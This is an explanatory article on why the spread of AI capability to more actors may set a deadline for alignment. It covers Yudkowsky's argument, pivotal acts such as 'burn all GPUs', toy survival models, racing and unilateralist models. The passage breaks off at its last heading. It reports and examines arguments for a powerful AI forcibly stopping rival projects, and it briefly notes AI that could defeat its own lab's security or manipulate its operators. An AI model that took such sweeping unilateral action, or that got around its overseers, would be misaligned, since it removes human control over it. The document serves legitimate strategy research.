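# How the spread of AI capability to more actors sets the deadline for alignment

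## What is spreading, and what the deadline is

Abilities that only one AI company has today tend to reach others later. The first company to build a system with a new ability usually spends a great deal on it, but others can later reproduce the ability for less, and sometimes they can download a system that has it. This spread is welcome for most uses of AI, but it becomes a safety problem if some future systems can cause a catastrophe, because the number of companies, states and groups able to cause one then grows with time. Some researchers conclude that alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, has a deadline, because somebody has to finish it, or end the danger another way, before a careless actor gets such a system. Others doubt that the deadline exists, or think that rushing to meet it is the greater danger.

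### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. To set them, a training program feeds the model data, measures how far the output is from the wanted output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

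Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips (GPUs), while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. The weights of the top openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that wants to stop anyone from training a dangerous model therefore has to watch a fairly small number of large data centres, but once copies are circulating, it has to watch small clusters everywhere.

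The distinction between training a model and running it is less sharp than it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, describes how developers have made significant gains by letting models do more computing before they answer. Someone with the weights and plenty of hardware can therefore get more out of a model than someone with only the weights.

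Most leading developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse requests, look for misuse and cut off customers. Open weights are published parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, points out that publication cannot be undone and that users can retrain the model to get around its built-in safeguards. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Here, a capable actor means a company, state or group that can build or run a system with a given dangerous capability. An ordinary customer of a closed model does not count, since the developer stays in control.

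### Alignment and dangerous capability

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is very capable. How much alignment is enough depends on the purpose. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, sets a low bar. He would accept an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad ability at or above the human level) that carries out one decisive task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current techniques are not on course to reach even that. The low bar matters for timing because an actor in a hurry needs only a system it can use once without disaster, which should take less time to build than one with perfect values.

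A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because the system acts against human intentions. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of designing biological weapons, exploiting security holes in software and evading human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released recent models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

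Barnett uses a wider definition. He counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can do catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that does, or if someone could modify it into either kind. This includes AI that automates AI research, which may look harmless but could let whoever runs it make rapid progress on better methods without a large training run. Under this definition, the danger starts earlier, so any countdown also starts earlier.

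### What widens access

Cheaper hardware is one cause of the spread. Chip makers keep raising the number of operations a dollar buys, so the same training run costs less each year.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Better methods and data raise it, and other developers get much of the knowledge behind these improvements from publications, from employees who change jobs, or by discovering it themselves.

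Published or leaked weights let an actor skip training altogether. A company may release the weights, or a rival, state or criminal group may steal them.

Pilz and colleagues put hardware and algorithms into one formula. Let *i* be the money spent on training. Hardware price performance, *f*ₕ, turns it into a number of operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, turns those operations into a level of performance:

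*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so the same performance takes less money to reach (the "access effect") and the same budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). A small developer can eventually match what the leader could do some years ago, but the leader has advanced since then. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a capability that someone has already reached. It depends only on *f*ₐ, and cheaper chips lower the cost further. The basic formula assumes that each actor has only the models it trained itself, but once weights are public, other actors need to pay only to run the model.

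### The time-limit claim

Point 4 of *AGI Ruin* is the best-known statement of the deadline. Yudkowsky's target there is the idea that humanity could just decide not to build AGI. GPUs are everywhere, he replies, and people constantly improve and publish the algorithms; two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors can. After them come "increasingly weak actors with a smaller and smaller fraction of total computing power". Together with the points around it, the claim comes apart into six premises:

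1. Some AI system will be able to kill everyone if it is unaligned, and nobody gets a second try after that failure.
2. Once one actor can build such a system, several others can within a few years, because hardware is widespread and methods keep improving and getting out.
3. The resources needed keep falling, so ever weaker actors follow and the number of capable actors has no natural ceiling.
4. Sooner or later, one of these actors will run such a system without having aligned it.
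5. One unaligned system is enough. The other actors, with whatever AI they have by then, cannot stop it or contain the damage.
6. If the powerful actors all hold back, they only postpone this outcome, unless progress in hardware and software stops completely across the whole world.

Somebody must therefore end the danger from everyone else's projects before the actor in premise 4 arrives. Yudkowsky adds that this will take an aligned and very powerful AI, because people could otherwise already do it without one.

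Premises 2, 3 and 6 are in point 4 itself. He argues for premise 1 at length elsewhere in the list and asserts premise 4 in a sentence. Premise 5 is mostly implicit in his repeated remark that a safe but weak AI would do nothing to stop the next project from destroying the world. He does not derive the figures of two years and five actors. In neighbouring points the next project arrives after six months, one year or three years, so the figures are best read as illustrations. The argument still holds if they are off by some factor, but the practical advice may not, because a leader with three years can do much more safety work than one with six months.

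Yudkowsky also separates the time limit from the lack of a second try. He thinks humanity would be in serious trouble if it had to solve alignment by a fixed date, even if it could experiment safely on the full-powered system as often as it liked. He thinks it would also be in serious trouble if it had unlimited time but only one attempt. He is pessimistic because he expects both constraints at once.

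### Three different deadlines

"The deadline" can mean any of three dates, and a measure that helps with one may not help with the others.

One deadline is the date on which the first actor, the leader, reaches a dangerous capability. Actors who reach it later are followers. The time between the leader's arrival and a follower's is the follower's lag, or the leader's lead. If the leader means to run its system at full power, it needs alignment by this date, whatever others are doing. The leader may also reach the date without noticing. Pilz and colleagues note that capabilities may appear abruptly as models improve, and that developers may discover a dangerous one only after release. The leader doesn't have to be one of the big spenders, either. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year,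 and related tools for biological design could matter for weapons.

Premise 4 is about a different date, when the first careless actor arrives. The number of capable actors affects this date only by changing the chance that one of them is reckless. That actor could be the first to arrive or the twentieth. Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety were running some of the large, well-equipped laboratories, and he named Facebook AI Research. The window is the time between the first actor's arrival and when too many actors, or actors who are too careless, have the capability, so its length is zero if the first actor is careless.

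The remaining date is the one after which nobody can reverse the spread. Barnett studies a closely related question, when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI development, and sorts the ways they could lose it by how reversible they are. Algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. Untracked chips are difficult to recover. Some political obstacles, such as the influence of AI companies or states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible. Creating a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo even if its developer never releases it, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines and there is no known way to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone. Barnett also warns that there is no clear "point of no return" and that governments may recognize it only after they have passed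 it.

These dates can fall in almost any order. Suppose a careful company reaches a dangerous capability in January, thieves copy its weights in June, and a careless group runs the model two years later. The point of no return is the theft in June, because after that there is little anyone can do to keep the group from getting the model. The point of no return can even come before the first dangerous system, if enough chips and good enough methods have already spread by the time the capability becomes achievable.

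### Ending the danger

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause a catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The term comes from MIRI (2017), which planned backwards from the goal of a good long-run future. In that plan, the goal requires a stable period in which people can think without hurry, and somebody must end the acute risk before that period can begin. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with a limited AGI, no more capable than the task demands, used by a project with a large enough lead to have time for substantial safety work.

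A pivotal act is a step, usually imagined as carried out with advanced AI, that ends the danger from other actors' AI projects. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs". He says he does not advocate this; the example indicates roughly how much power the real act would need. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines the term more broadly as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. An AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences would qualify, and so would one that lets human researchers think thousands of times faster than everyone else. Curing cancer would not qualify, because the development of dangerous AI would continue. A step that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent is also not pivotal, though it is highly desirable.

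The acute risk period could also end without any such act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but argues against relying on one institution or AI system for all of it, because an institution's willingness to do this is enough to cause harmful side effects. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI still wants to end the acute risk period, but it now hopes to do so through an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

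### The trade-off

An actor close to the frontier can attempt something decisive early, with a system it does not fully trust, or it can wait. Waiting makes any attempt safer if researchers use the time to study weaker systems, find faults and repair them. But it also gives more actors time to reach the same capability, and any of them may be careless. If only the leader pauses, its lead shrinks by a month for every month of safety work. If everyone pauses, the followers also arrive later, although according to premise 6 such a pause cannot last.

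MIRI wrote in 2017 that it did not expect most approaches to AGI to be alignable after the fact without delays of several years. If that is right, and if five other actors do catch up within two years, a leader that starts on alignment only once it has a dangerous system will not finish in time.

There are four main positions on what to do about this. One is to use the lead for a pivotal act, with an AI aligned just well enough for the task, before others catch up. Another is to stop the spread while few can build such systems, for instance through the treaty that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes. A third, more moderate position is that the leaders should use their lead to work on safety and slow down where necessary. AI company employees made a similar request when they asked Washington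 to support building tools to "pace" development, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Sceptics reply that wider access sets no deadline, because the biggest spenders keep moving ahead and can use their stronger systems to defend against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility of such a defence but doubt that it would work against biological weapons.

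## A simple model of waiting against acting

This section uses a simple illustrative model, made for this reference, to compare the downsides of waiting with the risk of acting early. Nobody has measured the model's inputs, so the values here are round guesses. The model is mainly useful for showing which inputs greatly change the best date to act and which hardly affect it.

### Building the model

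Let *N*(*t*) be the number of capable actors *t* years from now, and suppose that each of them causes a catastrophe with probability *p* a year, by accident or on purpose. Three actors with *p* at 1 percent create a risk of about 3 percent a year. Over a longer stretch, what counts is the total number of actor-years, the area under the curve of *N*. Three actors for two years make six actor-years, and so do six actors for one year. If the actors fail independently of each other, the chance of reaching year *T* without a catastrophe is

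*S*(*T*) = exp(−*p* ∫₀ᵀ *N*(*t*) d*t*)

There are several reasons to expect *N* to grow. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that extra training compute brings diminishing returns, so developers on small budgets may end up close to the leaders.

In year *T*, somebody attempts to end the danger from everyone's projects, through a pivotal act or some other decisive step. The attempt fails fatally with probability *q*(*T*). Safety work lowers *q* at a yearly rate *s*, so that *q*(*T*) = *q*₀e^(−*sT*), where *q*₀ is the risk of an attempt made today. With *s* = 0.5, *q* falls by 39 percent over a year. The chance of coming through both dangers is

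*W*(*T*) = *S*(*T*) × (1 − *q*(*T*))

To find the best *T*, consider a short delay. It reduces the chance of survival at the rate *p*·*N*(*T*), because every capable actor gets a little longer to cause a catastrophe. It also lowers *q*, which raises the chance of success, 1 − *q*, at the proportional rate *s*·*q*/(1 − *q*). Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best moment comes when

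*p*·*N*(*T*) = *s*·*q*/(1 − *q*)

As the number of actors grows, the left side rises. The right side falls, because there is less risk left for safety work to remove. If the left side is already larger today, the best choice is to act at once. With three actors, *p* at 1 percent and *q* at 50 percent, the left side is larger only if *s* is below 0.03, that is, if a year of safety work removes less than 3 percent of the risk.

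### A worked example

Suppose there are three capable actors today, their number doubles every year, the risk of failure today is 50 percent, *p* = 1 percent and *s* = 0.5.

| Year of the attempt | Capable actors | No catastrophe before it | Attempt succeeds | Overall survival | Overall survival if *N* stays at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 6 | 96% | 70% | 67% | 68% |
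| 2 | 12 | 88% | 82% | 72% | 77% |
| 3 | 24 | 74% | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 4 | 48 | 52% | 93% | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 96 | 26% | 96% | 25% | 83% |

With these numbers, the best time to act is after about 2 years, when the chance of survival is about 72 percent. Acting a year too early or too late lowers that chance by five or six percentage points, and a two-year error lowers it by more than twenty. Freezing the number of actors at three would move the best time to about 4.4 years and raise the chance of survival by about eleven percentage points, to about 83 percent.

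Waiting forever is the worst choice in both cases. Even with only three actors, each posing a 1 percent risk per year, the world has only about a 50 percent chance of lasting 23 years.

### From a tolerance for risk to a deadline

The same model gives a deadline once someone says how much risk they will tolerate. Suppose the limit is a 10 percent chance that some actor causes a catastrophe before the attempt. If *N* starts at three and doubles every year, the risk reaches that limit after about 1.8 years when *p* is 1 percent, and after about 4.7 years when *p* is 0.1 percent.

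Because the number of actors grows exponentially, a tenfold disagreement about how dangerous each one is moves the deadline by only three years. If *N* stayed at three, the same disagreement would move it from 3.5 years to 35. Someone who thinks the deadline is decades away has to believe either that the number of actors will stop growing or that *p* is many orders of magnitude lower.

The deadline also determines how fast safety research has to go. If *q* must fall from 50 to 10 percent by the time of the attempt, *s* has to be about 0.9 for a deadline of 1.8 years and about 0.35 for 4.7 years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies this problem in much more detail. In its model, a regulator promises to cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay, where the delay cap represents the lead over a rival. In Gan's scenario, the final AI system without safety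 work would carry about 57 times the risk that the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab puts all its computing power into safety, so the safety work takes at least 17 months. The lab has 30 months in total, including the time to build the system. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

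Gan fitted that productivity to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and points out that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Nobody has measured *s* either.

### Why well-meaning actors are enough

It is natural to read *p* as the chance that an actor is malicious or reckless, but honest mistakes can produce it too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if the step looks beneficial on balance. Their estimates contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful, and each member has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

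1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The most optimistic member decides for the whole group. In the paper's example, the true value of the step is −1 and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty. If each of *N* agents goes ahead with probability *p*, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is almost the same as exp(−*pN*) when *p* is small. The survival term in the model therefore amounts to this formula applied again each year.

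The curse also affects the attempt to end the danger. If several careful actors could make the attempt, each with its own estimate of *q*, the one who underestimates *q* most will tend to go first. The attempt then comes too early and is riskier than that actor believes. Bostrom and colleagues also include the reverse case, in which one party can block something that needs everyone's agreement, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify before it takes effect.

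Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people should make themselves less likely to act alone, for example by sharing information or following a majority vote. Even without talking to each other, they can demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version where good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, four agents do best if each acts only when it estimates the benefit to be at least 1. For the harmful step above, that threshold cuts the chance of a mistake from about 50 percent to about 9 percent. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, considers agents who learn from what the others do, unlike the naive agents in the basic model.

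In this section's model, such caution would make *p* fall as *N* grows. It works only for actors who know that others face the same choice and care about the common good, so it does the least to restrain careless ones.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an example. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* discusses that concession. But the historical record is a poor guide to catastrophes that kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record one.

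### When competition makes each actor less careful

So far *p* has not depended on the number of actors, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason why it might. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the team's safety level. The parameter *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, from *e* = 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to *e* = 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

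Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. On the other side, the team wins with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

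1 − *μ*/(*en*)

as long as *μ* is smaller than *en*. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80 percent of the time. More teams make the outcome worse because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never build.

In this model, the risk is higher when the teams can see everyone's capabilities. With two teams, it rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front.

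Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the big risks, and if capability matters much more than cutting corners, a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to about 1.3 percent. With *μ* = 1, the same change raises it from 56 to 72 percent.

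The race ends when the first team finishes, so the result applies mainly to the leader, not to careless followers who arrive years later. But similar pressure could act on followers too. If *p* in the worked example rises in proportion to *N*, the best time to act becomes earlier, moving from 2 years to about 1.3, and the chance of survival drops from 72 to 66 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result about the number of labs, using a newer model in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, while all labs share the risk of catastrophe. Each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the industry's total risk at a given pace doesn't depend on how many there are. If instead each lab adds a fixed amount of risk, each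 may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Under ideal open source, however, every lab in Gan's model publishes its findings about capabilities immediately. No lab can get ahead by racing, so they all slow down to the pace they would choose together. This is an argument against treating all spread as harmful, but its conditions are hard to meet because real releases come late, labs keep some research private, and publications also reach foreign rivals. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the labs have built AI that surpasses human experts, so it leaves out the later, weaker actors that the deadline argument is about.

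### Published models of when to act

The condition for the best moment has a close relative in the literature. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when humanity should launch a system far more capable than any human, given that waiting makes the launch safer but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. He assumes a death rate *m*₀ of 2.5 percent a year before the launch, and a much lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one, because such a system could cure diseases and ageing. If the launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at the rate *r*, the launch date with the highest life expectancy is

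*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If *m*₁ is close to zero, this becomes the condition derived above, with *m*₀ in place of *p*·*N* and *r* in place of *s*. With a launch risk that starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 0.5, the formula gives about 4.8 years, close to the 4.4 years for three capable actors. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since ordinary deaths cause about as much loss per year as three actors at 1 percent each. But the risk from actors rises as their number grows, while ordinary mortality stays roughly constant.

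Bostrom counts only the lives of people who exist now. By that standard, he finds that the optimal delay is usually modest, and that launching superintelligence can still be worthwhile for people who would otherwise die within decades, even at a very high risk of killing everyone. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he defers an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk to future work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The disagreement is largely about values, since someone who gives great weight to future generations will accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, even if many people alive today die waiting.

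Bostrom's more elaborate version lets the pace of safety work vary. Before the dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it in their work, so he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. For many of the model's settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a small number of years before using it fully. In the terms used here, *s* is highest just after the leader gets its system, which is also when the window opens.

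The leader may not be able to wait that long. Bostrom considers a pause by the leader alone relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce. But the pause can last only until competitors catch up, and he puts current leads at a few months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar pattern for two firms and a level of safety that rises steadily. The follower always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until either the safe level or the follower catches up.

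*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares the risk when the leader pauses alone with the risk when both sides pause. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader, and the dangerous stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed. The chance of catastrophe is 29 percent if the leader pauses alone at the best moment, and 6.7 percent if both sides keep to a 24-month pause. If the dangerous stretch takes 36 months instead, the figures are 49 and 26 percent. The inputs are assumptions, but a mutual pause does better in both cases.

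### Testing the assumptions

Several of the assumptions behind the worked example are doubtful, and they do not all fail in the same direction.

The model assumes that the actors are independent, but developers copy each other's methods, so their systems may share the same flaws or strengths. Suppose *p* is the same for every actor and equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, so that the average is still 1 percent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe over two years barely changes, from 88 to 89 percent, but over five years it doubles, from 26 to 53 percent. Long waits look better if there is a real chance that the danger does not exist, but waiting is still bad if it does.

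*The model assumes that the risk per actor is constant and that actors arrive gradually.* Later arrivals may be less careful, because they have smaller safety teams, or more careful, because they have seen accidents. They may also arrive all at once. Suppose *N* is 3 for a year and then jumps to 100 because someone publishes or steals the weights of a dangerous model. The best time for an attempt is then just before the jump, when it gives a 68 percent chance of survival. An attempt a year after the jump gives 29 percent. But the leader may not know when the jump will come.

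The model assumes that a failed attempt is fatal, which matches Yudkowsky's claim that nobody gets a second try. If some failures are harmless, or if tests reveal a dangerous system before anyone runs it at full power, acting early is less risky. Bostrom models such tests, setting the probability of failing each one equal to the system's true risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue the safety work if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. The value of the tests depends on whether the people in charge would wait after a bad result, which is harder when a competitor is close behind.

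The model assumes that a successful attempt ends the danger. If success might not last, and the chance of that is the same at every date, the probability of survival is lower throughout but the best date to act doesn't change. However, the chance probably does vary with the date. Disabling dangerous systems is harder once copies are running on many small computers than when three companies hold them all, which favours acting earlier.

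*Followers do not benefit from the leader's safety work.* If they adopted all of it, and *p* fell as fast as *q*, the best time to act would move from 2 years to about 3.2, with survival at 79 percent. Some published models come close to assuming such full adoption. For instance, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives both players in a race the same fixed rate of learning about safety. In practice, a careless actor may not adopt methods that cost money or slow its system down. Better methods could also lead someone to run a system they would otherwise have left alone.

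### What each position changes in the model

The table shows how some of the changes proposed in the debate affect the worked example. Each row makes only the change listed.

| Assumption | Best moment | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2.0 years | 72% |
| The attempt starts with a 20% risk of failure | 1.1 years | 84% |
| *N* stays at 3 | 4.4 years | 83% |
| Safety work is twice as fast (*s* = 1) | 1.7 years | 82% |
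| *p* is 0.1% | 3.8 years | 87% |

People who favour a decisive act before others catch up have to believe that the attempt can be fairly safe quite soon and that success would end the danger. MIRI's early plan for a limited AGI fits the first belief, since a narrower task may start with a lower *q*. If both beliefs are right, there is little reason to wait much beyond a year.

Those who want to stop the spread focus on *N*, and their case gets stronger the more pessimistic they are about alignment. Suppose an attempt today would fail 95 percent of the time, and safety work lowers the risk at a rate of only 0.1 a year. With *N* doubling, the best plan gives a 22 percent chance of survival. With *N* held at three, it gives 50 percent, after a wait of about 14 years. Freezing the spread now raises the chance of survival by 28 percentage points instead of eleven. This fits MIRI's later turn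 to advocating an international halt. The calculation assumes that the freeze holds for the whole wait, and Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, work might move to less scrupulous developers or states, or hardware and methods might keep improving until dangerous AI runs on consumer machines.

The moderate position, that leaders should use their margin for safety work, depends on *s*, the speed of that work. Doubling *s* raises survival to 82 percent, almost as high as freezing the number of actors would, and doing so wouldn't require control over anyone else. But if *s* stays low whatever the leaders do, their margin helps very little.

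Sceptics of the deadline dispute the left side of the condition, *p*·*N*. If *p* is practically zero, there is no hurry, and the best plan is to wait until *q* is negligible. Sceptics can also accept that *p* is 1 percent today but expect defences to improve. If *p* halves every time *N* doubles, because the leaders' stronger systems protect against weaker ones, the total risk stays at 3 percent a year however many actors join. If defences improve more slowly, the total risk still grows and the deadline returns at a later date.

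## The case for one decisive act before others catch up

The best-known advocates of a pivotal act are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who developed the idea at MIRI. They settled on it largely because every milder plan seemed to leave some later, less careful actor free to build a system that kills everyone. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt, but the older argument still matters because it determines how much alignment a leader would need, and when.

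### Why restraint by the leaders is not enough

In a September 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described a best case. For three months to two years, only a very few actors have AGI, and they can choose not to scale it up to the point where it destroys the world. After that, too many actors have the code, and one of them scales it up. The first actors' restraint protects humanity only during that initial period, so somebody has to use that time to stop the later actors.

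Bensinger sets out the reasoning more formally in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which he wrote after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for explicit premises. He argues that "STEM-level AGI", a system that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can, will pursue some goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. Because humans use resources and can interfere, he concludes that a system that doesn't value human survival would kill everyone if it had an easy and reliable way to do so.

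These premises describe what happens when developers make no special effort, so they apply to the world's least informed and least careful people, some of whom will have the technology if it spreads widely. Bensinger thinks people will very probably wipe themselves out less than five years after someone invents STEM-level AGI, and perhaps within three months or a year. He concludes that if building such a system makes sense at all, its obvious use is to keep other people's systems from destroying the world.

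The argument depends heavily on the claim about default goals. Someone who expects careless developers to produce systems that are merely unreliable has less reason to accept the conclusion, and would have to base the deadline on deliberate misuse instead.

### Whether an aligned leader is enough

Suppose the leader solves alignment completely. In the previous section's model, this reduces *q*, the risk that an attempt to end the danger fails, to zero, but it doesn't change *p*·*N*, the yearly risk from all the capable actors together. If the leader then uses its system only to run a profitable business, the world becomes less safe every year as more actors arrive. Bensinger similarly writes that even if careful developers could avoid the dangerous behaviour in their own systems, the technology would spread and someone would eventually run a powerful AGI without the safeguards.

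If the leader published its alignment methods, some followers would use them and prevent accidents, but this wouldn't prevent misuse or war. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, and some of them may intend harm. If dozens of actors have obedient systems that can design weapons and improve themselves, each has to worry that another will strike first. Where a surprise attack is likely to succeed, the actors most willing to launch one have the advantage.

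An aligned leader therefore still has to do something about the spread of AI capability. It could stop other projects by force, help governments control the technology, or build defences strong enough that later systems can do little damage. The case for a pivotal act assumes that government control and defences would come too late or fail.

### Why a weak AI would not do

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky denies that a system can be too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to stop other actors from building dangerous ones, though many people hope for such a system. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

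One of his reasons is that the rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the leader. If people could find a way to stop them without AI, they could do it now. So the AI has to contribute something its operators couldn't have worked out, which already makes it powerful. An AI that can defeat a rival laboratory's security and plans can probably also defeat those of the laboratory that built it.

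He also thinks that developers can't limit a system's ability to one narrow use. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because both take the same skills. Similarly, a system that can engineer microscopic machines for a permitted purpose can engineer them for other purposes, though its developers can try to make it refuse.

Training is also difficult, because a system can't learn to disable the world's chips by failing a thousand times without people noticing. It has to learn from harmless, easily repeated exercises, where it can fail a million times. Both its skill and its good behaviour must then carry over to a dangerous task it has never performed. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its designers' precautions keep working.

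The argument is vulnerable because it relies partly on a failed search. Nobody Yudkowsky knows of has named a weak act that would work, and he takes this as a sign that there is none. He told Ngo that if an AI that only proved mathematical theorems could save the world, he would put that line of research ahead of everything else, but he doesn't know of any theorem that would stop a rival. Ngo was more hopeful that developers could build systems that understand the world better than people do but have little tendency to pursue goals in it. He pointed to GPT-3, which could handle many reasoning tasks without being very "agentic". That example is much less persuasive now that developers deliberately train systems to carry out long tasks on their own.

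### Choosing the act that needs the least alignment

If the system has to be dangerous, its developers should give it the least dangerous task that is still sufficient. Yudkowsky uses destroying GPUs as an example that mildly overestimates the power required, but he does not propose it as that task. In the version he gave Ngo, self-replicating machines spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world. This would be a poor plan because the machines would have to find their targets in the full complexity of the outside world, and the developers would have to handle every added complication correctly.

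Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had in mind an act that it would be easier to align an AI to carry out, but he didn't name it because it too was far outside what was politically acceptable. His position is hard to assess because nobody else can check whether the unnamed act is easier or whether it would end the danger.

The conversation does show how Yudkowsky would compare candidates. Ngo suggested having the AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than engineering tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and it would need to understand the same subjects to build a successor or manipulate its operators. Ngo replied that solving intellectual problems seems safer than acting in the world. Yudkowsky rejected the distinction because every output that people read or use has effects in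 the world. He expected the first workable solution, if there ever is one, to consist almost entirely of keeping the system from thinking about subjects the task doesn't require.

A pivotal act can leave everyone's property intact. In an example from Arbital, an AI that its developers have barred from modelling human minds in detail builds a device for scanning brains and running them as software. Fifty researchers then work at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years for each day that passes outside. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they have much more time to work on it than everyone else. This plan requires AI that can build molecular machines, so the AI is no less dangerous to operate than one used for a destructive act.

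Bensinger distinguishes several levels of alignment a project could aim for. The most ambitious is "full value loading", giving the system all of humanity's core values. He thinks this is practically impossible for the earliest systems, and that people would first need long practice with easier tasks. A more modest goal is a system whose values are just good enough that it causes no catastrophe while it does powerful work. For a pivotal act, the system must also want to carry out the specific task its operators intend. If the act succeeds, researchers can take as long as they need over full value loading, so the deadline applies only to aligning a system well enough for one dangerous task.

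Bensinger expects even this reduced goal to be unachievable without breakthroughs, and the short window makes it harder. At the rate of safety work guessed in the worked example (*s* = 0.5), two years of work removes 63 percent of the risk that the attempt fails, while three months removes only 12 percent. A leader with three months therefore needs to have done nearly all the work before its system exists.

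### Why planning the act may itself do harm

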